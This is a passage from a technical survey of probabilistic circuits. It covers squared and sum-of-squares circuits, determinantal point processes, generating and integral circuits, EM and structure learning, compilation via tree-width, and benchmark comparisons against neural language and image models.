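where the sum runs over all links (u, v). If k links have both ends equal to 1, the value is (1 − k)², so the function has a hole at k = 1. Suppose a vtree puts the two ends of n separate links on opposite sides. Before squaring, the expression is a sum of n + 1 products, so 50 links need only 51 terms. An ordinary circuit needs exponentially many, because it has to build the function from non-negative products that are all zero wherever k = 1. On a suitable graph, every vtree separates many links. Loconte and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for ordinary circuits without a vtree.

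The reverse also happens. Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, read d yes-or-no variables as a binary number and make the probability proportional to that number plus one:

F(V) = 1 + V₀ + 2V₁ + 4V₂ + … + 2^(d−1) V_(d−1).

An ordinary circuit of size proportional to d can compute this sum, but a squared circuit must be built from a circuit that computes a square root of F, with values such as ±√2, ±√3 and ±√5. The matrix of F's values for any split of the variables has rank 2, because each entry is a number from the row plus a number from the column. The matrix of square roots lacks this pattern because it contains roots of many different primes, and a sum of these roots with rational coefficients is zero only if every coefficient is zero. Wang and Van den Broeck use this to prove that the rank of the square-root matrix,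 and so the size of the circuit to be squared, grows exponentially with d.

Adding several squares solves this problem. The square of a yes-or-no variable is the variable itself, so

F(V) = 1² + Σ_i (2^(i/2) V_i)²,

which has only d + 1 squares. Loconte, Mengel and Vergari (2024), in *Sum of Squares Circuits*, study sums like this in which all the squared circuits share a vtree. For some functions, these sums are exponentially smaller than both ordinary circuits with a vtree and single squared circuits. The result also explains why complex weights help: |a + ib|² = a² + b², so a squared circuit with complex weights is a sum of two real squares.

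It is unknown whether every small ordinary circuit with a vtree has a small equivalent that is a sum of squares. But if the variables have finitely many values, any circuit with a vtree, even one with negative weights, can be written as the difference of two sums of squares whose size is at most proportional to the cube of the original circuit's size.

Wang and Van den Broeck distinguish ordinary from squared circuits by how they sum over hidden variables. If f(v, z) is the circuit's output for observed values v and hidden values z, then Σ_z f(v, z)² gives an ordinary circuit, and (Σ_z f(v, z))² gives a squared one. Their Inception circuits sum some hidden variables inside the square and others outside it. Evaluating even a complete assignment then requires the expanded circuit. In one of their image tests, the best Inception circuit needed about 65,000 operations per group of variables for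 each example, compared with about 4,000 for the ordinary circuit.

None of this helps with copying. For two equal strings x and y, every circuit being squared must be zero wherever x and y differ, so the earlier rank argument still applies. If the vtree separates the strings, these circuits need at least 2^n product terms in total.

The benefits are less clear on real data than in the theorems. In the 2024 squaring experiments, squared circuits generally did better than ordinary ones on five continuous datasets. On gas-sensor readings, squaring raised the best average log-likelihood (higher when the model assigns more probability to new data) from 6.73 to 10.98. But *Sum of Squares Circuits* compared models with Gaussian leaves and about the same number of parameters, and the ordinary circuit beat a single real squared circuit on three of four datasets. Training the squared circuit was often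 unstable. Sums of squares did better than ordinary circuits, though using more than four squares added little.

Wang and Van den Broeck found that a squared circuit with only non-negative weights did better than an ordinary circuit with the same number of weights on all 20 datasets of binary variables they tested. When negative weights were allowed, the squared circuit did worse than the ordinary one on 15 of the datasets, partly because it overfitted the training data. On these datasets, the gain came from the extra components that squaring creates, not from the subtraction that negative weights allow.

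### Determinantal point processes and generating circuits

Determinantal point processes (DPPs) also depend on subtraction. A DPP over n items has an n × n matrix L, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The probability of selecting exactly the set A is

P(A) = det(L_A) / det(L + I),

where L_A keeps only the rows and columns for items in A, and I is the identity matrix. A second matrix, K = L(L + I)^(−1), gives marginals directly: the probability that the selection includes every item in A is det(K_A). Computing an inverse or a determinant takes time proportional to about n³. As Zhang and colleagues note, MAP queries remain NP-hard.

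In a DPP, selecting one item can make another less likely but never more likely. In the earlier example of two items with a similarity of 0.9, each item is selected with probability 1.19 / 3.19 = 0.37. If they were independent, both would be selected with probability 0.14, but the DPP gives 0.06. A world model needs both negative and positive dependence, and no DPP can represent the traffic example, in which rain makes a jam more likely.

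Honghua Zhang and colleagues proposed probabilistic generating circuits in 2021 to cover both. These circuits compute a polynomial with one symbol per yes-or-no variable, and each coefficient is the probability that exactly the variables in that term are true. For the traffic example,

g = 0.398 + 0.152 · x_rain + 0.192 · x_jam + 0.258 · x_rain · x_jam.

To compute a marginal, we replace the symbols of variables observed to be true with t, those observed to be false with 0, and the rest with 1. If k variables are observed to be true, the marginal is the coefficient of t^k. For rain, this gives g = 0.590 + 0.410t, so the probability of rain is 0.410. The fastest known method takes time proportional to circuit size times the number of variables. With 100 variables, a marginal can take about 100 times as long as in an ordinary circuit of the same size.

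For the two-item DPP, the polynomial is

g = [(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 0.81 · x₁ · x₂] / 3.19.

The subtracted term makes the items less likely to appear together. For larger DPPs, a polynomial-size generating circuit computes a determinant, but it needs negative weights. Arbitrary negative weights can produce coefficients that aren't valid probabilities, but the restrictions on L prevent this in a DPP.

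Broadrick and colleagues prove that generating circuits are at most polynomially more compact than circuits for the network polynomial, if those can also have negative weights. To convert one, we divide each symbol x_i by a second symbol x̄_i, which stands for the variable being false, and multiply the whole polynomial by all the x̄_i. For the two-item DPP, this gives

[x̄₁x̄₂ + x₁x̄₂ + x̄₁x₂ + 0.19 · x₁x₂] / 3.19.

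Observing that an item was selected sets its x̄_i to 0, so a circuit that kept the divisions would divide by zero. A 1973 method by Volker Strassen removes them. For a circuit of size s over n variables, the division-free circuit has size at most proportional to s · n² and answers any marginal query in one pass. For a DPP, this circuit may not be decomposable, so we can't confirm that its marginals are correct just by checking the graph.

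Broadrick and colleagues show that when the variables in a generating circuit have four or more values, even the probability of one complete assignment is #P-hard to compute. A model can avoid this by encoding each value as a separate yes-or-no variable.

### Continuous hidden variables

Some hidden causes vary continuously, like the strength of a storm. Gennaro Gala and colleagues developed probabilistic integral circuits, in which an integral replaces the sum over a hidden variable:

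p(x) = ∫ p(z) · p(x | z) dz.

This is a mixture with infinitely many components, and a function with few parameters can describe all of them. For some families, such as Gaussians with linear relationships, the integral has an exact formula. In general, we have to approximate it by evaluating the function at N points and taking a weighted sum.

Suppose storm strength z is uniform between 0 and 1, and rain and a jam each have probability z², independently given z. The table shows the results of dividing the range into N equal intervals and using the midpoint of each.

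| Points | P(rain) | P(rain and jam) | P(jam given rain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3125 | 0.1602 | 0.5125 |
| 4 | 0.3281 | 0.1897 | 0.5781 |
| 16 | 0.3330 | 0.1993 | 0.5986 |
| Exact integral | 0.3333 | 0.2000 | 0.6000 |

Each of the first three rows comes from an ordinary circuit with N components of weight 1/N. Its probabilities add up to one, and its marginals and conditionals are exact for the distribution it represents. But the circuit only approximates the continuous model, so if we take the continuous model as the world model p, and q is the reported probability, |q − p| is no longer zero. We can estimate this error by doubling N and seeing how much the answers change. If we treat the 16-point circuit as the world model instead, inference is exact again, but the model only allows 16 storm strengths.

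Evidence can make a grid too coarse. Suppose 100 days share the same z, and it rained on 30 of them. The posterior of z is then centred near 0.55 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The nearest points on either side in a four-point grid are 0.375 and 0.625, so the grid would miss most of the peak.

The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables in a single integral. With 16 points per variable, three variables need 4,096 grid points. If the variables form a tree in which each depends only on its parent, we can integrate them one at a time, using N² weights per link for N points per variable. A neural network can provide those weights by computing p(z | parent) at the grid points. The weights are then fixed numbers, so we can answer queries without the network.

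### Weights from a neural network

In a conditional circuit, a neural network takes an input u, such as a photograph, and outputs the weights and leaf probabilities for a circuit over other variables y. Xiaoting Shao and colleagues developed conditional sum-product networks this way. If the weights at each sum node are non-negative and add up to one, the circuit represents a valid distribution p(y | u). A small circuit can then represent complicated relationships between u and y, because the network can learn a complicated mapping from u to the circuit's parameters.

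Suppose a camera image leads the network to change the traffic circuit's weights from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.2. The probability of rain and a jam is then 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.588, and the probability of a jam is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. The probability of rain given a jam and this image is 0.588 / 0.70 = 0.84. These calculations are exact given the weights, but they can't correct errors in the network's image processing.

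Nor does exactness extend to the image itself. The circuit has no distribution over u, so it can't tell us how probable an image is or which images would go with a jam. If something blocks half the camera's view, an exact answer would have to average over everything the missing half might show:

p(y | u₁) = Σ_u₂ p(u₂ | u₁) · p(y | u₁, u₂),

where u₁ is the visible part and u₂ the missing part. Even with a circuit for p(u₂ | u₁), we could not move this sum down to the leaves, because the weights depend on u₂ through the network. With 20 missing yes-or-no inputs, we would in general have to run the network about a million times. Training a second network to estimate the average would bring back amortized inference, and with it the possible pressure toward hidden search.

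In the cipher example, a network that receives the key and the message can compute the scrambled text and set each leaf to 0 or 1. A small conditional circuit can therefore represent the cipher exactly, but only in the forward direction. Similarly, in diagnosis, if the network receives the diseases and the circuit models the symptoms, computing the probability of a disease given the symptoms also requires summing over the network's inputs. If the network receives the symptoms instead, the circuit gives that probability directly, but the network has to learn the inference from effects to causes that the circuit was supposed to compute.

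## How circuits are learned from data or compiled from other models

Queries on a finished circuit take little computation because most of it happens earlier, when a program builds the graph and sets its weights. In a circuit with a million edges, a conditional query takes two upward passes, or two million edge visits. Training takes an upward and a downward pass for every example, so 100 rounds through 60,000 examples take 1.2 × 10^13 edge visits, the same number as six million conditional queries.

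### Expectation-maximization

If we knew which child each sum node used for every training example, we could set the weights by counting. A child used in 30% of the cases that reach its sum node would get weight 0.3. But the choice of child is a hidden variable. Expectation-maximization (EM) replaces the missing counts with expected counts, which it computes from the current weights:

1. Evaluate every node on example x in an upward pass.
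2. Send a flow of 1 down from the root. A product node passes its whole flow to each child, a node with several parents adds up what it receives, and a sum node n divides its flow F_n(x) among its children: F_nc(x) = F_n(x) · w_c · N_c(x) / N_n(x).
3. Add up the flow on each edge over all examples. This is the expected number of times the data use that edge.
4. Divide each edge's total by the total for its sum node, which gives the new weights.

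Suppose we observe ten days of weather and traffic and start from the two-component traffic circuit, with weights 0.3 and 0.7. The third column is the posterior probability of component 1 for each kind of day.

| Day | Number of days | P(component 1) | Expected count, component 1 | Expected count, component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, jam | 4 | 0.837 | 3.349 | 0.651 |
| Rain, clear | 1 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.645 |
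| Dry, jam | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Dry, clear | 4 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 3.940 |
| Total | 10 | | 3.889 | 6.111 |

The new weights are 0.389 and 0.611. The same rule updates the leaves, so the probability of rain in component 1 becomes (3.349 + 0.355) / 3.889 = 0.952, and that of a jam becomes 0.893. In component 2, the probabilities of rain and a jam become 0.212 and 0.250. The circuit's probability of rain with a jam rises from 0.258 to 0.363, closer to the observed share of 0.4, and the likelihood of all ten days rises by a factor of about 1.75. Further rounds improve the fit again. EM never lowers the likelihood of the data, but it can stop at a local optimum.

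In a deterministic circuit, each example uses exactly one child of every sum node it reaches, so the counts are known and a single round finds the best weights. The deterministic traffic circuit would get a root weight of 5/10 for rain, and jam probabilities of 4/5 on rainy days and 1/5 on dry ones.

Each round of EM needs the posterior of the hidden variables. A circuit computes it exactly, so fitting the weights of a fixed graph doesn't require a separate inference network. A variational autoencoder, a neural model with continuous hidden variables, cannot compute this posterior exactly. As Peharz explains, its designers train an inference network alongside the model to approximate it.

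### Mini-batches and overfitting

Ordinary EM goes through the entire dataset before it changes any weight, which is slow when there are millions of examples. An older shortcut computes the flows on a small batch and moves every weight part of the way toward its new value:

w′_c = (1 − α) · w_c + α · F_nc / Σ_k F_nk.

Dividing by the node's total flow is a problem when the node is almost irrelevant to the batch. Its flows are tiny, but the division scales them up, so its parameters change as much as any other node's.

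Liu and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, derive a replacement. They show that a round of ordinary EM maximizes a linear approximation of the log-likelihood, minus a penalty for moving away from the current distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new joint distributions over observed and hidden variables. A batch contains less information than the full dataset, so they multiply the penalty by a factor γ greater than 1. The best weights are then

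w′_c ∝ T_n · w_c + α · F_nc, with α = 1/(γ − 1),

where T_n is the probability that the circuit uses node n before it sees any data. The size of the step now depends on F_n / T_n, the node's importance for the batch relative to its usual importance. In their example, a circuit represents a curve with two peaks and the batch is a single point under the left peak. The ratio is 1.9996 for the sum node that handles the left peak and 0.0004 for the one that handles the right, so the update leaves the right peak almost unchanged.

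On 768-variable patches of small photographs, the new rule converged faster and reached a higher likelihood than full-batch EM, the older shortcut and Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks. This was a preliminary test with one circuit design and one dataset.

Large circuits also overfit when data are scarce. Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, link this to sharp optima, where a small change in the weights lowers the likelihood a lot. They measure sharpness by the sum of the second derivatives of the log-likelihood, one for each weight. For a single example, its size is

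Σ (F_nc / w_nc)²,

with the sum running over all weighted edges. One upward and one downward pass supply every term, whereas in a large neural network an exact calculation is usually infeasible. Penalizing this quantity directly would mean solving a cubic equation for each weight. They penalize the first derivatives instead, which leaves a quadratic with the solution

w_nc = [F_nc + √(F_nc² + 4λμF_nc)] / (2λ).

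Here μ sets the strength of the penalty and λ makes the weights add up to one. The formula raises small weights. With μ = 0.1, two edges that carry 90% and 10% of the flow get weights of 0.86 and 0.14.

Suresh and colleagues tested the penalty on 20 standard datasets of binary variables. With 1% of the training data, it reduced the average negative log-likelihood on new data by 7.1%. With 10%, the reduction was 0.3%, and with all the training data, the penalty made the results 0.3% worse. Earlier remedies include adding a small constant to every count, switching off random parts of the circuit during training, and pruning edges that carry little flow.

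### Choosing the graph

EM needs a graph to start from. LearnSPN, the 2013 algorithm by Gens and Domingos, builds one by dividing a table of data in which each row is an example and each column a variable:

1. If the columns fall into groups that a statistical test finds independent, create a product node with one child per group.
2. Otherwise, cluster similar rows and create a sum node with one child per cluster, weighted by its share of the rows.
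3. Repeat on each smaller table until only one column is left, which becomes a leaf.

On the ten days above, rain and jams are clearly dependent, so the algorithm might cluster the days into a mostly wet group and a mostly dry one. If rain and jams look independent within each group, it creates a product node for each group, which reproduces the traffic circuit's graph. The algorithm never revises a decision, so a bad split near the root affects everything below it.

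Another approach starts from the dependence between pairs of variables. The Chow–Liu algorithm computes the mutual information of every pair and keeps the tree of links with the largest total. If rain and jams share 0.10 bits, jams and accidents 0.06, and rain and accidents 0.02, it keeps the first two links. A hidden Chow–Liu tree gives each observed variable its own hidden variable with K states and places the links between the hidden variables. When the tree is a chain, the result is an HMM. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and K = 32, the 783 links have 32² weights each, or about 800,000 in total.

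A third approach fixes the layout in advance, often with random splits, and learns only the weights. The layout can then be chosen to suit GPUs, which are fast at large, regular operations such as matrix multiplication. A circuit with a learned layout usually consists of many small, irregular operations instead. Peharz recalls that his first attempts, which treated every node as a separate operation, were poorly suited to GPUs. Random sum-product networks (RAT-SPNs) grouped nodes into vectors but were still about 50 times slower than an ordinary neural network of similar size. Einsum networks (2020) compute a whole layer of sums and products in a single call, which reduced the slowdown to about five times.

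Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck (2024) found in *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* that much of the remaining time went into moving data. In a circuit with 150 million edges, most product nodes had 256 parents, and the GPU reloaded each node's value for every parent. Their system, PyJuice, assigns a block of sum nodes to one processor, which loads each input once for the whole block. In a fully connected layer of 1,024 sum nodes, using blocks of 32 reduces the number of times each input is loaded from 1,024 to 32. The work inside a block is also a matrix multiplication, for which GPUs have special circuitry. The table gives the time in seconds for one round of training on 60,000 examples with a single 24-gigabyte GPU.

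| Layout | Edges | Fastest earlier system tested | PyJuice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular image regions | 829 million | 1,535 | 57 |
| Random splits (RAT-SPN) | 132 million | 375 | 14 |
| Hidden Chow–Liu tree | 633 million | 143 | 25 |
| HMM | 1.17 billion | 4,040 | 40 |

The programs in *Speeding up Log-Sum-Exp* (2026) run the upward pass about 1.7 times as fast as PyJuice on hidden Chow–Liu trees with 4 to 32 states. Other researchers replace the dense blocks of weights with sparser Monarch layers.

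Faster computation can reduce precision, even though the method is mathematically exact. Programs store the logarithms of probabilities because the probability of a whole image is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, and every sum node has to convert them back. In the 2026 tests, PyJuice's default log-likelihoods at 32 states differed from a reference calculation by an average of 0.016 per image, which is an error of about 1.6% in the image's probability.

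### Latent variable distillation

Faster hardware does not guarantee better weights. EM has to discover what the hidden states should stand for, and in a very large circuit it often settles on a poor answer. Anji Liu, Honghua Zhang and Guy Van den Broeck developed latent variable distillation, in which a trained neural network suggests the hidden states:

1. The neural network turns each piece of an example, such as a patch of an image or a stretch of text, into a list of numbers that reflects its content.
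2. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into K groups, and each group's label becomes a value of the corresponding hidden variable.
3. The circuit trains on the data and labels together. The labelled hidden variables now count as observed, so EM has much less to guess.
4. Training continues on the data alone, and EM can change what the states mean.

In the traffic example, a network that had seen weather maps might label each day as part of a wet or a dry spell. We could then set the circuit's starting weights by counting how often it rained in each kind of spell, instead of choosing them arbitrarily. After training, the circuit answers queries without the network, but its states still reflect whatever distinctions the network had learned.

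### Compilation and tree-width

Compiling an existing Bayesian network into a circuit needs no data, but the size of the result depends largely on the network's tree-width.

To find the tree-width of a Bayesian network, we drop the arrowheads and link any two variables that share a child. We then remove the variables one at a time. Before removing a variable, we link all its remaining neighbours to each other, because summing it out makes them depend on one another directly. The width of a removal order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when we remove it. The tree-width is the smallest width of any order.

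For example, four variables might be linked in a square, A–B–C–D–A. Removing A links its neighbours B and D, which leaves a triangle. Removing B, which now has neighbours C and D, leaves a single link. No variable has more than two neighbours when it is removed, and no other order gives a smaller maximum, so the tree-width is 2.

The width depends heavily on the order in which variables are removed. In a star with one central variable and 20 others around it, removing the centre first links all 20 to each other and gives a width of 20, while removing the outer variables first gives a width of 1. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so compilers rely on rules of thumb.

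Darwiche's compiler records these removals as a circuit. Removing a yes-or-no variable with w neighbours takes a table with 2^(w+1) entries.

| Model | Variables | Tree-width | Entries in the largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 10 | 2,048 |
| 30 × 30 grid | 900 | 30 | 2.1 billion |
| One symptom with 20 possible causes | 21 | 20 | 2.1 million |

Tree-width gives an upper limit on the size a circuit needs, but regularities in the model's numbers can make the circuit much smaller. Suppose the symptom in the last row appears exactly when the patient has at least one of 20 independent diseases. A circuit can go through the diseases in order and record only whether any has occurred so far. That takes two nodes per disease instead of a table with two million entries. Compilers that translate the model into logic first can exploit such patterns, but they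 still cannot handle a model without them, such as a large grid with arbitrary numbers.

Peharz describes using probabilistic circuits to break encryption with leaked measurements of a chip's power use. An attacker takes these measurements while the chip encrypts and uses them to make uncertain guesses about the values inside the calculation. The steps of the cipher connect these guesses to the secret key in a large graphical model. Attackers usually run an approximate inference method on this model, with few guarantees. Peharz and his co-authors compiled large parts of the model into a circuit, and exact inference recovered the key far more often, even from noisier measurements.

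Decision trees are easier to convert into circuits. Each decision becomes a sum node whose weights are the fractions of training examples that took each branch, and each leaf gets a simple distribution over the features. The circuit can make the same classifications as the tree and also handles missing features by summing them out.

### Uncertainty about the circuit itself

EM chooses one set of weights, but ten days of data are compatible with many. A Bayesian treatment gives the weights θ a prior and averages predictions over their posterior:

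P(x | D) = ∫ P(x | θ) · P(θ | D) dθ.

Bayesian learning differs from a query on a fixed circuit because the parameters θ are uncertain, as well as the variables inside the circuit. In a circuit with two components, the likelihood of each example is a sum of two terms. The likelihood of N examples is a product of N such sums, which expands into 2^N terms, one for each way of assigning the examples to components. Smoothness and decomposability do not help, because every example depends on the same unknown weights. Peharz concludes that Bayesian learning partly conflicts with tractability.

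Determinism removes the conflict for the weights, because each example then contributes a single product of weights and the likelihood depends only on the counts. With Dirichlet priors, which act like imaginary extra observations, the posterior has a closed form. If we start with one imaginary case of each outcome in the deterministic traffic circuit, four jams on five rainy days give a jam probability of (4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 0.71 for the next rainy day, compared with 0.80 from counting alone.

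The same priors let us compare graphs. One graph might treat rain and jams as independent, and another might split on rain and give each branch its own jam leaf. Averaged over all possible weights, the probability of the ten days is 1/7,683,984 under the first graph and 1/2,494,800 under the second, so the data favour dependence by about 3 to 1. If we used only the best-fitting weights for each graph, the ratio would be about 7 to 1, because that comparison doesn't penalise the second graph for having more weights.

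Without determinism, we have to approximate the posterior over the weights. Gibbs sampling does this by repeatedly drawing the hidden choices for each example given the current weights, which is easy in a circuit, and then drawing new weights from a Dirichlet distribution given those choices. Like other Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, it can be slow. Martin Trapp and co-authors extended it to sample the circuit's graph as well as its weights.

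With more than a few variables, there are too many graphs to average over, even when each graph's score has a closed form. One option is to represent the posterior over graphs with a circuit. TRUST, a method that *How to Marginalize in Causal Structure Learning?* (2025) builds on, uses a circuit for the distribution over orderings of the variables in a Bayesian network. Queries about the orderings are exact for that circuit, but the circuit only approximates the true posterior.

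### SymCircuit

Ju (2026), in *SymCircuit*, trains a neural network to propose graphs. The network is a Transformer that writes a circuit as a sequence of symbols, such as "sum node with two children" or "leaf for variable 7". At each step the program blocks any symbol that would break smoothness or decomposability, so every finished sequence is a valid circuit. The program then fits the circuit's weights and rewards the network according to R(S), the average log-likelihood of the N training examples under graph S. If π is the network's distribution over graphs, training maximizes

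E[R(S)] − α · KL(π ‖ P₀).

The second term is the entropy regularization, which keeps the network from settling on a single graph. P₀ is the distribution the network starts with after learning to imitate circuits that LearnSPN produced. The best possible distribution is

π*(S) ∝ P₀(S) · P(D | S)^(1/(Nα)).

With α = 1/N the exponent is 1, and Ju says the result is the exact Bayesian posterior over graphs. But P(D | S) here uses the best-fitting weights instead of an average over weights, which changed the odds in the traffic example from 3:1 to 7:1. P₀ also isn't a true prior, because LearnSPN has already used the data.

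The training target is further from the posterior in the experiments, which use α = 0.01 with 16,181 examples, giving an exponent of about 0.006. If one graph makes the data 1,000 times as probable as another, the ratio between them should be 1,000 to 1 in the posterior, but it is only 1.04 to 1 in the training target. Ju acknowledges that the trained network spreads its probability much more widely than Bayes' rule would. The network also performs amortized inference over graphs, so this stage relies on a trained approximation even though queries on the finished circuit are exact.

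Most symbols in a sequence follow automatically from earlier ones. A circuit for the smaller dataset has 50 to 100 symbols but only three to six real decisions, which set how many children each sum node has. Ju updates the network only on these decisions, which removes much of the noise from training. With this change, 120 trial circuits gave better results than 4,000 had given before.

The table shows the average log-likelihood on new data, where higher is better.

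| Dataset | Variables | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | LearnSPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | 16 | −6.229 | −6.105 | −6.093 |
| Plants | 69 | −16.43 | −15.77 | −12.98 |

On NLTCS, a survey dataset, the network recovers about nine tenths of the performance it lost in imitating LearnSPN, but it still doesn't beat that greedy algorithm. On Plants it recovers about a fifth, though it was still improving when Ju stopped training after 25 rounds. The grammar allows sum nodes to have only two or three children, which may account for part of the remaining gap.

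Ju also averages the predictions of ten sampled circuits and attributes 85% of the predictive variance on NLTCS to differences between the circuits' graphs. Because the exponent is 0.006, much of that variance may come from the training settings rather than from uncertainty in the data.

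## How accurately circuits model text and images compared with neural networks

Researchers measure how well a model fits ordinary text and photographs by the probability it assigns to data held out from training. Worst-case bounds on circuit size do not show how well circuits do on this measure. On the standard benchmarks, the best circuits come close to neural networks for single letters but fall well behind for words and images.

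### Bits and perplexity

If a model gives a text x of n characters the probability p(x), its score is

bits per character = −log₂ p(x) / n.

Lower scores are better. Guessing evenly among 27 symbols scores log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits per character. For images, the same formula gives bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, and guessing evenly among 256 values scores 8 bits per dimension.

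Language models usually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers report a model's perplexity, which is 2^(bits per token). A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

No model can reach an expected score of zero, because text and images are partly unpredictable. The expected score is the entropy of the data plus the model's divergence from the true distribution. Nobody knows the entropy of English, but it cancels when we subtract the scores of two models on the same data. The difference in bits therefore measures how much further one model is from the true distribution than the other.

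### Monarch layers

An HMM with h states has h² transition probabilities, so one with 32,768 states has more than a billion. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, replace this dense matrix with two sparser steps. Arrange the h states in a square grid with √h rows and √h columns:

1. The first layer of sum nodes can change a state's row but not its column.
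2. The second layer can change its column but not its row.

Each step connects each of the h states to √h others, so the two steps need 2h^1.5 weights. This reduces 256 weights to 128 for 16 states, and 69 billion to 268 million for 2^18 states. Any state can still reach any other, but by only one route, and routes share weights, so the transition probabilities can no longer all vary freely. Both steps are ordinary sum nodes, so the circuit remains smooth and decomposable and its marginals remain exact.

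The design comes from circuit multiplication. Multiplying two circuits with √h states each gives a circuit with h states in which the same weights appear many times, and a Monarch layer lets the repeated weights differ. Starting training from such a product, in a version with three steps and 2^15 states, improved the score on Text8, a benchmark of English text with 26 letters and a space, from 1.88 to 1.81 bits per character.

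The savings allowed Zhang and colleagues to increase the number of states from 2^15 to 2^19. The table gives their results on Text8.

| States | Dense HMM, operations per character | Dense HMM, bits per character | Monarch HMM, operations per character | Monarch HMM, bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^12 | 17 million | 1.908 | 0.5 million | 2.041 |
| 2^14 | 268 million | 1.726 | 4.2 million | 1.824 |
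| 2^15 | 1.07 billion | 1.687 | 12.6 million | 1.747 |
| 2^18 | – | – | 268 million | 1.609 |
| 2^19 | – | – | 805 million | 1.578 |

The dense model is more accurate than the Monarch model with the same number of states. But when both use 268 million operations per character, the Monarch model is better by 0.12 bits because it can have 16 times as many states.

### Scores against neural networks

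The next table compares Monarch circuits with the strongest neural models that Zhang and colleagues list, all of them diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Finding the exact probability that a diffusion model gives to a text or an image usually takes too much computation, so the model's score is an upper bound and the true gap may be larger. LM1B is a collection of sentences with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. ImageNet32 and ImageNet64 are collections of small photographs.

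| Benchmark | Measure | Earlier circuit | Monarch circuit | Diffusion model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text8 | bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | at most 1.47 | 0.10 bits per character |
| LM1B | perplexity | 320.78 | 190.34 | at most 40.24 | 2.24 bits per token |
| ImageNet32 | bits per dimension | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 | 2,765 bits per image |
| ImageNet64 | bits per dimension | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.40 | 11,428 bits per image |

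On Text8, the Monarch circuit did better than some neural models, including an earlier diffusion model that scored at most 1.61 bits per character. It also generated 256 characters in 0.017 seconds, against 3.6 seconds for that diffusion model. The circuit trails the stronger diffusion model by 0.10 bits per character. This adds up to about 26 bits over 256 characters, so the stronger model gives a typical passage of that length at least 50 million times as much probability. The last doubling of the number of states improved the circuit by 0.03 bits per character. Even if later doublings helped as much, the circuit would need more than ten times as many states to match the stronger model.

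The gap is much wider on LM1B, where the diffusion model gives each token at least 4.7 times as much probability on average as the circuit does. A compression program based on the Monarch circuit would reduce a 3,072-byte ImageNet32 image to about 1,774 bytes, and one based on the diffusion model would reduce it to about 1,429 bytes.

These baselines date from 2017 to 2024 and are older than today's best models. The text comparison also leaves out autoregressive Transformers, which predict one token at a time. The gap between circuits and the best current neural models is probably larger than the table shows.

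Part of the gap on images arises because Zhang and colleagues save computation by dividing each image into 8 × 8 patches and modeling each patch independently. The left half of a picture therefore has no effect on their circuit's predictions for the right half, while the neural models use the whole picture.

Published image scores for circuits also vary with how researchers encode colour. The same method scores 4.01 on ImageNet32 after a conversion that discards some colour information, so that score cannot be compared with the neural models' scores, which were measured on the original images.

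### How much dependence image circuits learn

In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) trained hidden Chow–Liu trees on 16 × 16 crops of ImageNet32 images. For 563 ways of dividing a crop in two, they measured how much information the two parts share under the circuit. A hidden variable with h states connects the two parts, so they can share at most log₂ h bits.

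With 2,048 states, the circuit's two parts could share at most 11 bits of information, but they shared only 3.62 bits on average. Doubling the number of states raises the limit by one bit, but it raised the amount the parts actually shared by an average of only 0.23 bits.

Shao and Liu estimated how much information the two parts of a real image crop share by training neural networks to match one part with the other. They tested how well each network picked the right match from 4,096 candidates. The networks' success implies that the parts share an average of at least 8.37 bits. The circuits had therefore learned less than half of the dependence in the data, although they had enough states to represent more of it. This matters for conditional queries because the shared information determines how much observing one part can change the prediction for the other.

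Shao and Liu conclude that both learning and the number of states limit these circuits. By choosing better trees and starting weights, they improved the score by 9 to 12 nats per crop (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or about 0.02 bits per dimension. Their best circuit, with 1,024 states, scores 2,455.89 nats per crop, or 4.61 bits per dimension. The Monarch circuit scores a similar 4.62 with 16 times as many states, but the two scores are not directly comparable because larger crops give the circuit more context for each pixel.

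### The output bottleneck

In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the causes of the gap by treating both circuits and Transformers as next-token predictors. They identify bottlenecks in how a model turns its internal state into a prediction and in how it combines information from the preceding text.

An HMM predicts the next token by averaging:

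P(v | prefix) = Σ_j P(state j | prefix) · P(v | state j).

The probability an HMM gives a token is a weighted average of the probabilities its states give that token, so it can exceed one half only if at least one state's probability does. Each state can give more than half its probability to only one token. With 128 states and a vocabulary of 50,257, at most 128 tokens can ever receive more than half the probability, however predictable another token is from the preceding text.

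A Transformer computes a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. This allows even a two-number internal state to make any token almost certain. For example, if the tokens lie around a circle and the internal state is an arrow from its center, the arrow's direction selects a token, and a longer arrow makes the choice more certain.

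To test how much this difference matters, Zhao and colleagues built two hybrids. The Logit-HMM is an HMM with a softmax output, and the Prob-Transformer is a Transformer that has to average fixed distributions as an HMM does. On a word-completion task and two collections of English text, the softmax version of each model did better.

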